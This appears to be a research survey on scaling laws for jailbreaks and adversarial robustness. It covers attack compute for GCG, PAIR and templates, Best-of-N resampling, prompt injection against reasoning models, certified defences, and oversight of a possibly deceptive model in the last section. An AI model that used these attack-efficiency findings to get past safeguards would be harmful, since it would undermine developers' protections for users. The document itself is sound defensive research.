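
### When the attack changes

Developers rarely know which attack a model will face after release. Howe and colleagues therefore tested the adversarially trained models against attacks that differed from the training attack in one of several ways.

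| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | Robustness held at every size |
| GCG | BEAST | Robustness held at every size |
| Random search | GCG | Small models improved from above 95% attack success to below 75%; large models gained less |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string near the end of the text | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or levelled off |
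| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No size was reliably robust |

The first test changed only the search budget, and robustness against 64 iterations carried over to 128, as it did for image classifiers trained with a good search. But doubling the budget is a mild test compared with the 270-fold increase in the image experiments. In the July 2024 experiments, the test attack ran three times as long as the training attack. Ten rounds of adversarial training brought the test attack's success rate on film reviews below 20% for larger models, but only to about 50% for smaller ones.

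The BEAST result is limited evidence because BEAST was a weaker attack than the one used in training. It still shows that the models had learned more than how to recognise GCG's output, since BEAST chooses its tokens differently and adds 25 instead of ten.

Training on random search, a weaker attack, gave much less protection against GCG, which still broke most models easily in both the July 2024 post and the final paper. The post found that only larger models gained any robustness to GCG, and suggested that they had learned to ignore a suspicious ending. The final paper found that small models gained more. By then, Howe and colleagues were training the smallest models for up to 250 rounds of random search and testing with a much longer GCG attack, and either change could explain the different result.

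The last two tests changed the threat model by moving the attack string, while GCG still searched over ten-token strings for the same number of iterations. Moving the string to nine-tenths of the way through the text defeated some small models, and placing it first defeated the defence at every model size.

For example, a model that ignored the last ten tokens of every prompt would be perfectly robust to any ten-token string added at the end, even if the attacker could try them all, but it could remain completely vulnerable to a string at the start. More search during training would not reveal this weakness, because the training attack only adds strings at the end. Nobody has shown that the trained models used such a rule, but the experiments can't rule out something similar.

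How well robustness carried over also depended on the task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model stayed robust on spam when the string moved to near the end of the text, but it did not on the harder task of comparing replies for harm. The test with the string at the start used only one random seed because it required a lot of compute. A language model processes text from left to right, so an attacker who changes only the ending can reuse the computation for everything before it, while changing the first token means processing the whole prompt again.

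These results show that generalising to a longer search and generalising to a different threat model are separate problems. A developer can prepare for a longer search by training the model against a good search, and larger models needed fewer rounds of this training. To prepare for a different threat model, the developer needs to know which inputs an attacker may submit, or to have a model that generalises well beyond its training examples. Larger models generalised better when the threat model changed slightly, but none did so reliably when the attacker's string moved to the start of the input.

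### How defence costs grow with model size

Canale reanalysed the public data from these experiments to measure how much defence compute a model of a given size needs. Canale registered the method and decision rule before looking at any outcomes, which left less room to choose the analysis with the most striking result.

The main analysis covers eight Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on the spam task with two random seeds each. For each run, Canale added up the compute spent on searching and training until a 128-iteration GCG attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The success rate also had to stay at or below 10% at the next evaluation, and the model could lose no more than two points of accuracy on unmodified emails.

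All 16 runs reached the target. The defence compute they needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N for this family, so defence compute as a share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42.

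The other tasks gave similar or lower exponents.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Password match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

Canale treats the word-length result as undetermined because its interval comes too close to 1 after correcting for multiple analyses. On spam, the exponent stayed between 0.45 and 0.61 when Canale changed the target, the number of attack iterations, the way of counting parameters or the rule about the next evaluation. It ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 when Canale left out one model size at a time.

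By contrast, no model trained only against random search, the weak attack, reached the 10% target against GCG on any of the four tasks. GCG's lowest success rates against these models were between 15% and 35%, so Canale could not estimate an exponent. Any estimate of the resources needed for robustness therefore depends on the attack used in training. If that attack is weak enough, a model may never reach the target, however many rounds it is trained for.

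The main weakness of the spam estimate is the training schedule. Smaller models trained for more rounds against a search that grew more slowly, which may have inflated the compute needed to attack them and made the exponent look too low. The exponent was 0.25 for the four smallest models, which shared the same schedule, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show how much the schedule mattered. The exponent may also rise with model size, though the evidence for this wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06). If it does rise, a forecast based on 0.60 would underestimate the compute needed to attack much larger models.

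### Reconciling the two results

Howe and colleagues found that attack scaling outpaces adversarial training, while Canale concluded that scaling helps the defender. Both can be right, because Howe and colleagues kept the model the same and increased the defence compute, whereas Canale kept the attack at 128 iterations and made the model larger.

A 128-iteration attack takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, while Canale's exponent of 0.60 implies that the defence against it takes only about four times as much. Across model sizes, the attacker's compute therefore grows roughly as the defence compute raised to the power 1/0.60, or 1.67. This exponent is well above 1 and roughly quantifies the long-run trend that Howe and colleagues expected might favour the defender.

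This number holds only if the attacker runs the same search on every model. If the attacker also doubles the number of iterations, then at the illustrative slope of 0.5 the defender would need four times as much compute to hold the success rate down. That increase alone would cancel the saving from a model about 30 times larger, since 30^0.40 is about 4. The outcome depends on whether attackers' budgets grow faster than the cost of running the models they attack. Neither paper measures this, but Gleave's point that larger models are more valuable to exploit suggests that budgets might grow faster.

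### From classifiers to deployed models

The adversarial training results all come from classifiers, where mistakes are clearly defined. They apply most directly to content filters, which are also classifiers. A model that writes free text can fail in many more ways, and its developers have to decide what counts as a failure before they can train against it. The models were also small by current standards, and Canale's analysis stops at 2.6 billion parameters.

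The range of defence budgets was also narrow. Adversarial training used between about 0.01% and 1% of pretraining compute in most Pythia runs, and no more than about 0.01% in the Qwen2.5 runs. The largest Pythia models had only five rounds. Slopes measured over such a range may not hold for a developer who uses a hundred times more compute. A more efficient search for training examples could also change the slopes, and Howe and colleagues suggest searching a model's internal activations instead of its text.

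The experiments included one addition to adversarial training that requires little compute, a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. BEAST's strings were hard to catch this way because they made the least probable passage even less probable in only two of 21 attacked examples. Unmodified examples also varied so much in probability that any threshold would either miss attacks or block ordinary text.

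A bug sometimes undercounted the FLOPs of attacks on the 11.6-billion-parameter model. Howe and colleagues corrected this for spam by assuming that attacks on this model used the same share of pretraining compute as attacks on the other sizes. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed number of iterations, but the largest model's position on the spam plots depends partly on it. They also had to estimate the amount of pretraining text for Qwen2.5, so comparisons of these shares between the two model families are approximate.

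The plots also compare the total compute used for a defence with the compute used to attack a single example. On spam, defences used about 10^15 to 10^19 FLOPs, and attacks on one email used about 10^11 to 10^16. Gleave described the difference as orders of magnitude and called it a major problem for defenders. But a developer runs adversarial training once, while this kind of attacker has to run a new search for every email. Suppose the defence takes 10^17 FLOPs and an attack with a 2% chance of success takes 10^13. An attacker who tries many emails then uses about 5 × 10^14 FLOPs per success, and matches the developer's total after about 200 successes. A spammer would reach that number easily. Someone who needs only one success would use far less compute than the developer, and an attacker who found a string that worked on many emails would not have to repeat the search.

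## Other measures of attacker and defender strength

The exponents for small classifiers describe attackers who run the same gradient-guided search with more or less compute. Attackers can also switch to a method that needs less compute, make more attempts, or use a more capable model to write their prompts. Developers can let a model reason for longer before it answers. The balance between attack and defence looks different depending on which of these is measured.

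### The cheapest attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues calculated how many floating-point operations three attacks on language models used. GCG uses gradients to guide a search over tokens, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure, and the third attack inserts the request into ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten steps for each of 200 harmful requests, and the total includes the operations used by an 8-billion-parameter model that judged the answers.

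The table gives the average compute per request, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs), that an attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

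Between the smallest and largest models, the compute needed for GCG rose by a factor of about 20, and the compute needed for templates by a factor of 2.8. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so the work factor for a 50% success rate rises only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs.

The 20-fold rise also overstates how much harder the larger model is to break. Each GCG step runs the target about 130 times, and each run takes about 14 times as much computation at 7 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion. The judge's size is the same for every target, which makes the rise smaller for templates. The success rates after ten steps don't depend on the computation per step. They show a clear gain against GCG but hardly any against the other two attacks. Ten steps is very few for GCG, which Howe and colleagues ran for up to 128 iterations.

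Safety training can even make a model more vulnerable to an attack the training wasn't designed for. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. This training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that GCG's strings look nothing like the training prompts. For templates alone, the effort needed to break the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

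An attacker can also run the search on a model other than the target. Strings that GCG found on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests against Qwen3-8B, a model 16 times larger. This approach took little compute, but further search on the small model did not help much.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* found that attacks based on rewriting prompts use compute more efficiently than those based on optimisation. It models attack success with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A method whose success levels off early can still be the best choice for an attacker with little compute.

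### Repeated attempts

The simplest way for an attacker to use more effort is to make more attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) submitted randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests until one worked or they reached 10,000 attempts. They checked every apparent success by hand. They succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time. A single unaltered attempt against Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded on 0.6% of the requests.

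Success followed an approximate power law in the number of attempts N:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of requests still unbroken, which shrinks as N^(−b). The success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, which gives b ≈ 0.28. If the same law held for another hundredfold increase, the success rate would be about 93% after a million attempts.

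Hughes and colleagues predicted the final success rates from only the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break. Resending a successful prompt worked only about 20% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that Hughes and colleagues drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped sampling each request after its first success. The attempts therefore weren't a fixed number of independent trials, and two ways of estimating the exponent disagreed more on these data than on a comparable set without early stopping.

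Feng and colleagues assumed that hit rates follow a beta distribution, which gives a power law of this kind. The chance that all N attempts at a single request fail falls exponentially with N, but the average over many requests falls more slowly because the hardest ones remain.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out when the average becomes exponential too. For a large number of samples k, they derive

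share unbroken ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

If some requests have hit rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is 0 and only the power law remains. If no request's hit rate is below some positive minimum, μ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. With a minimum hit rate of 1%, for example, the exponential part alone falls to about 0.00004 after 1,000 samples, compared with about 0.06 for a power law with exponent 0.4.

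In their experiments, resampling a model's answers alone gave the slower law, a power law. Adding an adversarial string to the prompt produced the faster law on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but a stronger GPT model still followed a power law under attack. The form of the law can therefore change when the attacker combines repeated sampling with a good search.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and this explanation of the exponential. Biroli attacked open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters by adding random noise to their inputs, and fitted a statistical model in which hit rates are approximately log-normal. Such a distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising as attempts increase. In one experiment it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred.

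Biroli's law, fitted to the first 100 attempts on two Qwen2.5 models, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts with a typical error of a factor of 1.2. The beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. If Biroli is right, a developer who assumes a fixed exponent will underestimate an attacker who can make many attempts.

Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the size of the test set. In a set of 400 requests, the hardest one eventually accounts for nearly everything that is still unbroken, and its survival falls exponentially. In larger sets, the exponential decline began later. But these results don't settle the dispute, because Biroli tested random noise, while Halder and colleagues got their exponential results from optimised strings, which may really remove the safest requests.

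Biroli's model also implies that the ranking of two models by how easily they break can reverse as the number of attempts grows. If their average resistance is equal, the model whose requests vary more in difficulty is easier to break with few attempts but harder to break with many.

All of these curves depend on what counts as a success. In a blind check of Biroli's data, people confirmed 14% of the answers that one automatic judge had marked as harmful and 79% of those that another had. Biroli's law extrapolated well with either judge, but the absolute rates were very different. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

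### The attacker's capability

The number of attempts doesn't measure an attacker's skill. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) varied that skill in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. They used language models to attack other language models in ways that mimic human testers, and compared more than 500 attacker-target pairs.

They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The gap is the attacker's log-odds of a correct answer minus the target's. For the median target, the fitted law is

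log-odds of attack success = 1.73 · gap − 0.79

The table applies this law to a target that answers half of the questions correctly.

| Attacker's test score | Gap | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 73% | +1 | 72% |

On this measure, neither side gains if attackers and targets improve together. An attacker of fixed ability, such as a human tester, would do worse against each new generation of models. But a model that stays in use without further training would become easier to attack as better attacking models appear, so a success rate measured only with today's attackers may soon be out of date.

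The law has exceptions, including some early Llama models, so resistance doesn't depend only on general capability. The law also covers only attacks that work by writing persuasive or misleading prompts. GCG doesn't require skill at writing such prompts. In experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, some strings that GCG found by searching on a very weak model also worked on a much stronger one.

### More reasoning by the defender

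Adversarial training happens before a model is released. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, can also use compute on each input as it arrives. Gluch and colleagues proved that this can help the defender in a specially constructed task.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how long the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker spent. The models had no adversarial training on the tasks. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage. The attacker controlled that passage and wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer.

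Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort. For a fixed effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though it sometimes rose at first, probably because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. The success rate of attacks hidden in web pages fell similarly and reached zero in most settings.

In a less artificial test, forty human testers attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16. Of the prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This is a real improvement, but a person who could make 23 attempts at the highest level would still usually succeed.

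Zaremba and colleagues also found exceptions. Longer reasoning gave little protection on requests for potentially harmful information, where the attacker could often find a wording that the rules didn't clearly forbid. It also failed against attackers who could insert enough freely chosen vectors into the model's input, though ordinary users don't have that access. Other attacks made o1-mini reason less, which removed some of the protection.

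Later experiments reproduced much of this pattern. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions hidden in other text, up from 35% with the shortest. It also became better at keeping secrets in its instructions. On harmful requests, longer reasoning again made little difference. The attacks came from fixed collections, so these results don't show how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts to the longer reasoning.

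Longer reasoning became a disadvantage when Wu and colleagues counted a failure anywhere in the reasoning, as if an attacker could read it. By this measure, the share of hidden instructions that one 14-billion-parameter model resisted fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Every extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful. If the risk is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one failure is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

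How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret revealed in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a malicious instruction repeated there may have no effect if the model doesn't act on it. Hiding the reasoning helps, although a model that uses tools while it reasons can cause harm before it gives a final answer.

Reasoning also gave limited protection in the image tests of Zaremba and colleagues. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the largest amount of reasoning shown in those tests reduced attack success only from 46% to 39%. The attacker had designed the images for a different model. McDonald and colleagues proposed that reasoning can help only if the model already understands attacked inputs well enough to follow its instructions.

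One experiment tested three related image-and-text models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model was instructed to ignore text in the image, while PGD altered the image to make the model repeat that text. The instruction did not help the model without adversarial training, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. For the model with the most adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1, leaving the attacker much further from its goal.

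Another reasoning model, with 20 billion parameters, also gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. In these experiments, reasoning made adversarial training more valuable but was a poor substitute for it.

### Scale and geometry in image classifiers

Researchers have also tried to make image classifiers robust by scaling up adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues describe a 2024 classifier with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples. It classified 83.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly without an attack and 71% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, the latter more than ten points above earlier work. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which suggested that scaling up existing methods is highly inefficient and that a new approach is needed.

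Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason for the slow progress. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated how many dimensions the set fills. Their main measure starts from the variances λ of sampled images along perpendicular directions:

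dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If a set of images varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, its dimension is 10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. On this measure, the photographs of one class have a dimension of about 10, but the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class have a dimension of about 3,060. The network therefore classifies as cats, for example, a vast number of images that no person would recognise as cats.

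A set that extends in almost every dimension of a space passes close to almost every point in it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with ellipsoids in the space of CIFAR-10 images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions, and about 50 when it had all 3,072. If the images that a network confidently classifies as cats form such a high-dimensional set, a dog picture is likely to have one of them nearby.

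Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as this account predicts. Even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than natural images have. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires reducing this difference, which would be a much larger task than removing a few isolated failures.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the measured dimension depends on how the images were sampled. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network became confident. If a network needs only a small change to classify noise as a cat, the samples will still look like noise and have almost as many dimensions. A robust network usually needs a larger change, which could lower the measured dimension even if the full set of images it classifies as cats were just as large.

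### Why one exponent cannot settle the balance

Gradient search takes more compute against larger models, but attackers can avoid much of the extra compute by using templates that need little. Attackers also benefit from more attempts. Longer reasoning helps defenders when the rules are clear and the reasoning is hidden. The capability gap favors whichever side improves faster, so it can only shift against a released model that no longer changes.

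An attacker needs only one method that works, so these effects do not average out. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed for GCG grew roughly as the 1.1th power of model size, and the compute needed for templates as the 0.4th power. If both trends continued, the difficulty of breaking larger models would depend on templates, however much compute GCG needed.

The opposite holds for a developer who must correct several kinds of failure. Canale proved in a simple model that the fastest-growing burden eventually dominates. Suppose that the burden of correcting one kind of failure is 100 · N^0.5 and that of another is N^1.2, with N measured in units of the smallest model. The first burden is larger until N reaches about 700, so someone who measured only small models would estimate an exponent near 0.5, when the long-run exponent is 1.2.

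An exponent of 1.2 is unfavourable if the developer's safety budget grows in proportion to model size. But developers who increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, N, use training compute that grows roughly as N². If the safety budget is a fixed share of that compute, it will grow faster than the compute required, which scales as N^1.2.

Canale therefore treats an exponent as specific to the combination of risk, training method and evaluation. The earlier findings on attacks that Canale collected differ on whether larger models are more robust. One attack needed fewer examples in the prompt to succeed against larger models, while models trained on human feedback became harder for testers to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. A comparison of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters found no relation between size and robustness within a model family.

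## Methods that aim beyond the training attack

Four lines of research try to make robustness independent of the search used in training. Certificates cover every allowed input. Relaxed and latent adversarial training still use an adversary but don't require it to produce a real input. The fourth uses a model's weights, instead of tests, to calculate how often the model fails.

### An upper bound through one layer

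Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the lower bound that an attack gives. If the bound shows that the correct class always keeps the highest score, the input has a certificate.

The simplest such method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could take. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for one layer with weights W. The centres of these ranges pass through the weights as usual, and the distance from centre to edge changes from ε to |W| · ε, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

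Take a classifier with inputs a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, two ReLU units and a score that is correct when positive:

u = ReLU(a + b), v = ReLU(a − b), score = u − v

If an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and a − b lies between 0 and 0.4. Neither range goes below zero, so the ReLU leaves both values unchanged. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for every allowed change, and this guaranteed lower bound is a certificate.

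The true worst score is 0.6. The bound is lower because it combines the smallest u with the largest v, even though u is smallest when a is low and v is largest when a is high. At ε = 0.25, u ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and v from 0 to 0.7, so the bound falls to −0.2. The true worst score is 0.3, so the classifier is still robust, but interval bounds can't prove it. In deeper networks these errors build up from layer to layer.

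### What a proof costs in accuracy

Tighter bounds exist, but they make worse training objectives. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoothness of the loosest bounds, which makes them easier to minimise. The best current methods mix an attack with interval bounds:

(1 − α) · loss on attacked inputs + α · loss from interval bounds

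After training, a complete verifier tries to prove that the network is robust on each image. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied α on Tiny ImageNet in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Lowering α made the network more accurate and at first raised the share of images with a proof, but below a certain point the proofs began to fail.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, certified accuracy is still far below the accuracy that networks keep under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust network on the public leaderboard RobustBench correctly classifies 93.6% of unmodified images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, for SortNet, an architecture built to limit how much its outputs change when the input changes. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness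 with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) had already raised SortNet's figure to 41.78% by adding generated images to the training data, but that figure is still 33.5 percentage points below the RobustBench network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

Most of this gap disappears when the networks have the same architecture. Melis and colleagues trained pairs of seven-layer networks, one with adversarial training and the other with their certified method, in which the second network also learns from the first one's outputs.

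| Images and ε | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | Certified training, AutoAttack | Certified training, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the gap between the first and last columns is about six points. The leading adversarially trained network is much larger than these, and larger networks have helped certified training for per-pixel changes less than they have helped adversarial training. Altstidl and colleagues did not try larger versions of SortNet because the resources needed for training grew too fast.

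Certified training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that accuracy fell from 73.55% to 53.69%. This limits certified accuracy too, because an image counts towards it only if the network classifies the unmodified version correctly.

AutoAttack's errors explain little of the gap on the certified networks. At ε = 8/255, the attacked and proved accuracies differ by less than one point, so AutoAttack missed very few failures. It is unknown whether the same is true of the adversarially trained networks, because the verifier proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. AutoAttack may be just as accurate on them, but results on a network trained to be provable can't establish that.

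### Limiting a network's sensitivity

Designers can also build a network so that small changes to the input can't have large effects. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output scores by more than L · d. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate:

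certified distance = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the network's answer can't change within a distance of 0.35. Computing this distance takes one run of the network.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value for L, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, which would shrink the certified distance in the example to about 0.0003. Designers therefore use layers that can't stretch distances, such as weight matrices that only rotate or reflect their input, and train the network to produce large leads.

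This approach has begun to benefit from scale. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images within a distance of 36/255, using a network with 512 million parameters and generated training data. On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at the same distance and 22.4% at a distance of 1. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at a distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

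The 81.7% is not comparable with SortNet's 42%, because it was measured under a much smaller threat model. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, about twelve times as far as 36/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tested one network under both threat models. The network had certificates for 70.6% of images at a distance of 36/255, but was only 21.0% accurate against an attacker who could change every value by up to 8/255.

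### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can give almost any classifier a certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. When an attacker moves the image a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps most of the old cloud, so the vote can't shift very far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies gives the winning answer, that answer stays the same within a distance of

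R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25, a 90% vote gives a certified distance of 0.32 and a 99% vote gives 0.58.

An evaluator can only estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to pick the leading class and 10,000 more to calculate a lower bound on p, with a 0.1% chance of error. If the bound is below 50%, the classifier gives no answer. The estimate holds even against an attacker, because the evaluator draws the noise and the attacker cannot influence it.

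The number of copies limits the distance anyone can certify. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is only 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.99931, which gives a distance of 3.2σ. This cap explains the zeros in the ImageNet results of *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), which also used 10,000 copies.

| Noise σ | Largest possible distance | Certified at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
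|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 81.1% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.20 | 66.2% | 60.7% | 54.0% | 46.4% | 39.4% |

More noise allows larger distances but makes the classifier less accurate. Using more copies raises the limit slowly, from 3.2σ to only 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, and takes more computation. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The paper reports a speed of 825 images per second on one A100 chip, so 100,000 copies of a single CIFAR-10 image take about two minutes.

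Smoothing suits straight-line distance much better than per-pixel limits. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certificates for 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.75. A corner of the per-pixel box with ε = 8/255 is more than twice that far from the original image.

### What a certificate needs

All these methods replace the search for attacks with a proof, which requires an exactly defined threat model. For example, a proof can cover every image within a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, but it cannot cover "any prompt that a determined person might think of" because that phrase does not define an exact set of inputs.

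A certificate also proves only that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that the classifier stays wrong for all similar images. Certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer when the model runs. For a model that writes free text, a proof would also need an exact rule for which answers count as failures.

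Language models also pose a technical obstacle, because their attention layers, which determine how much each token influences the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant. The effect of a small change can grow without limit as the inputs get larger. Researchers have designed replacements with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

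### Describing a failing input instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training, unlike certificates, can work with a set of inputs that is only vaguely specified. Christiano proposed that the adversary describe a situation in which the model would behave badly, without having to produce an actual input. The description, which Christiano calls a pseudo-input, might be "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave in that situation, and training penalises the model accordingly.

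The model has to behave acceptably on every input, but it doesn't have to perform well on all of them. It may make honest mistakes or fail to do anything useful, but it may not deceive. Christiano hoped that this weaker requirement would make training only a little harder.

Some descriptions would be unfair to any model. Nobody could train a model to behave well on "inputs that make this model behave badly", so Christiano wanted to restrict what the adversary may submit. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger replaced the restriction with a weighting by probability. The overseer estimates two quantities and multiplies them:

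P(an input after release fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given such an input)

Suppose the overseer estimates a 2% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear in an input after release, and a 90% chance that the model would misbehave if they did. The model receives a penalty for a 1.8% risk, although nobody has the factors. The same weighting deals sensibly with a trigger that may never occur, such as a text whose hash is all zeros, because the first probability is close to zero and so the penalty is too.

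The second probability is the hard one to estimate. The overseer can't run the model on texts containing the factors, so the 90% has to come from understanding how the model works. Hubinger argued that this might be feasible because a condition can affect the model's behaviour only if the model can test for it, so the overseer can ignore conditions the model can't test for. He also proposed building the overseer from the model itself, strengthened with human help and extra computation, so that it would recognise every condition the model can recognise.

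If the overseer is built from the model, a deceptive model might produce a deceptive overseer. Hubinger suggested using an earlier version of the model that developers still trust. If that version detected a problem, developers could search the saved versions for where it first appeared and retrain from just before that point. This works only if the model can't learn to fool the overseer between two checks.

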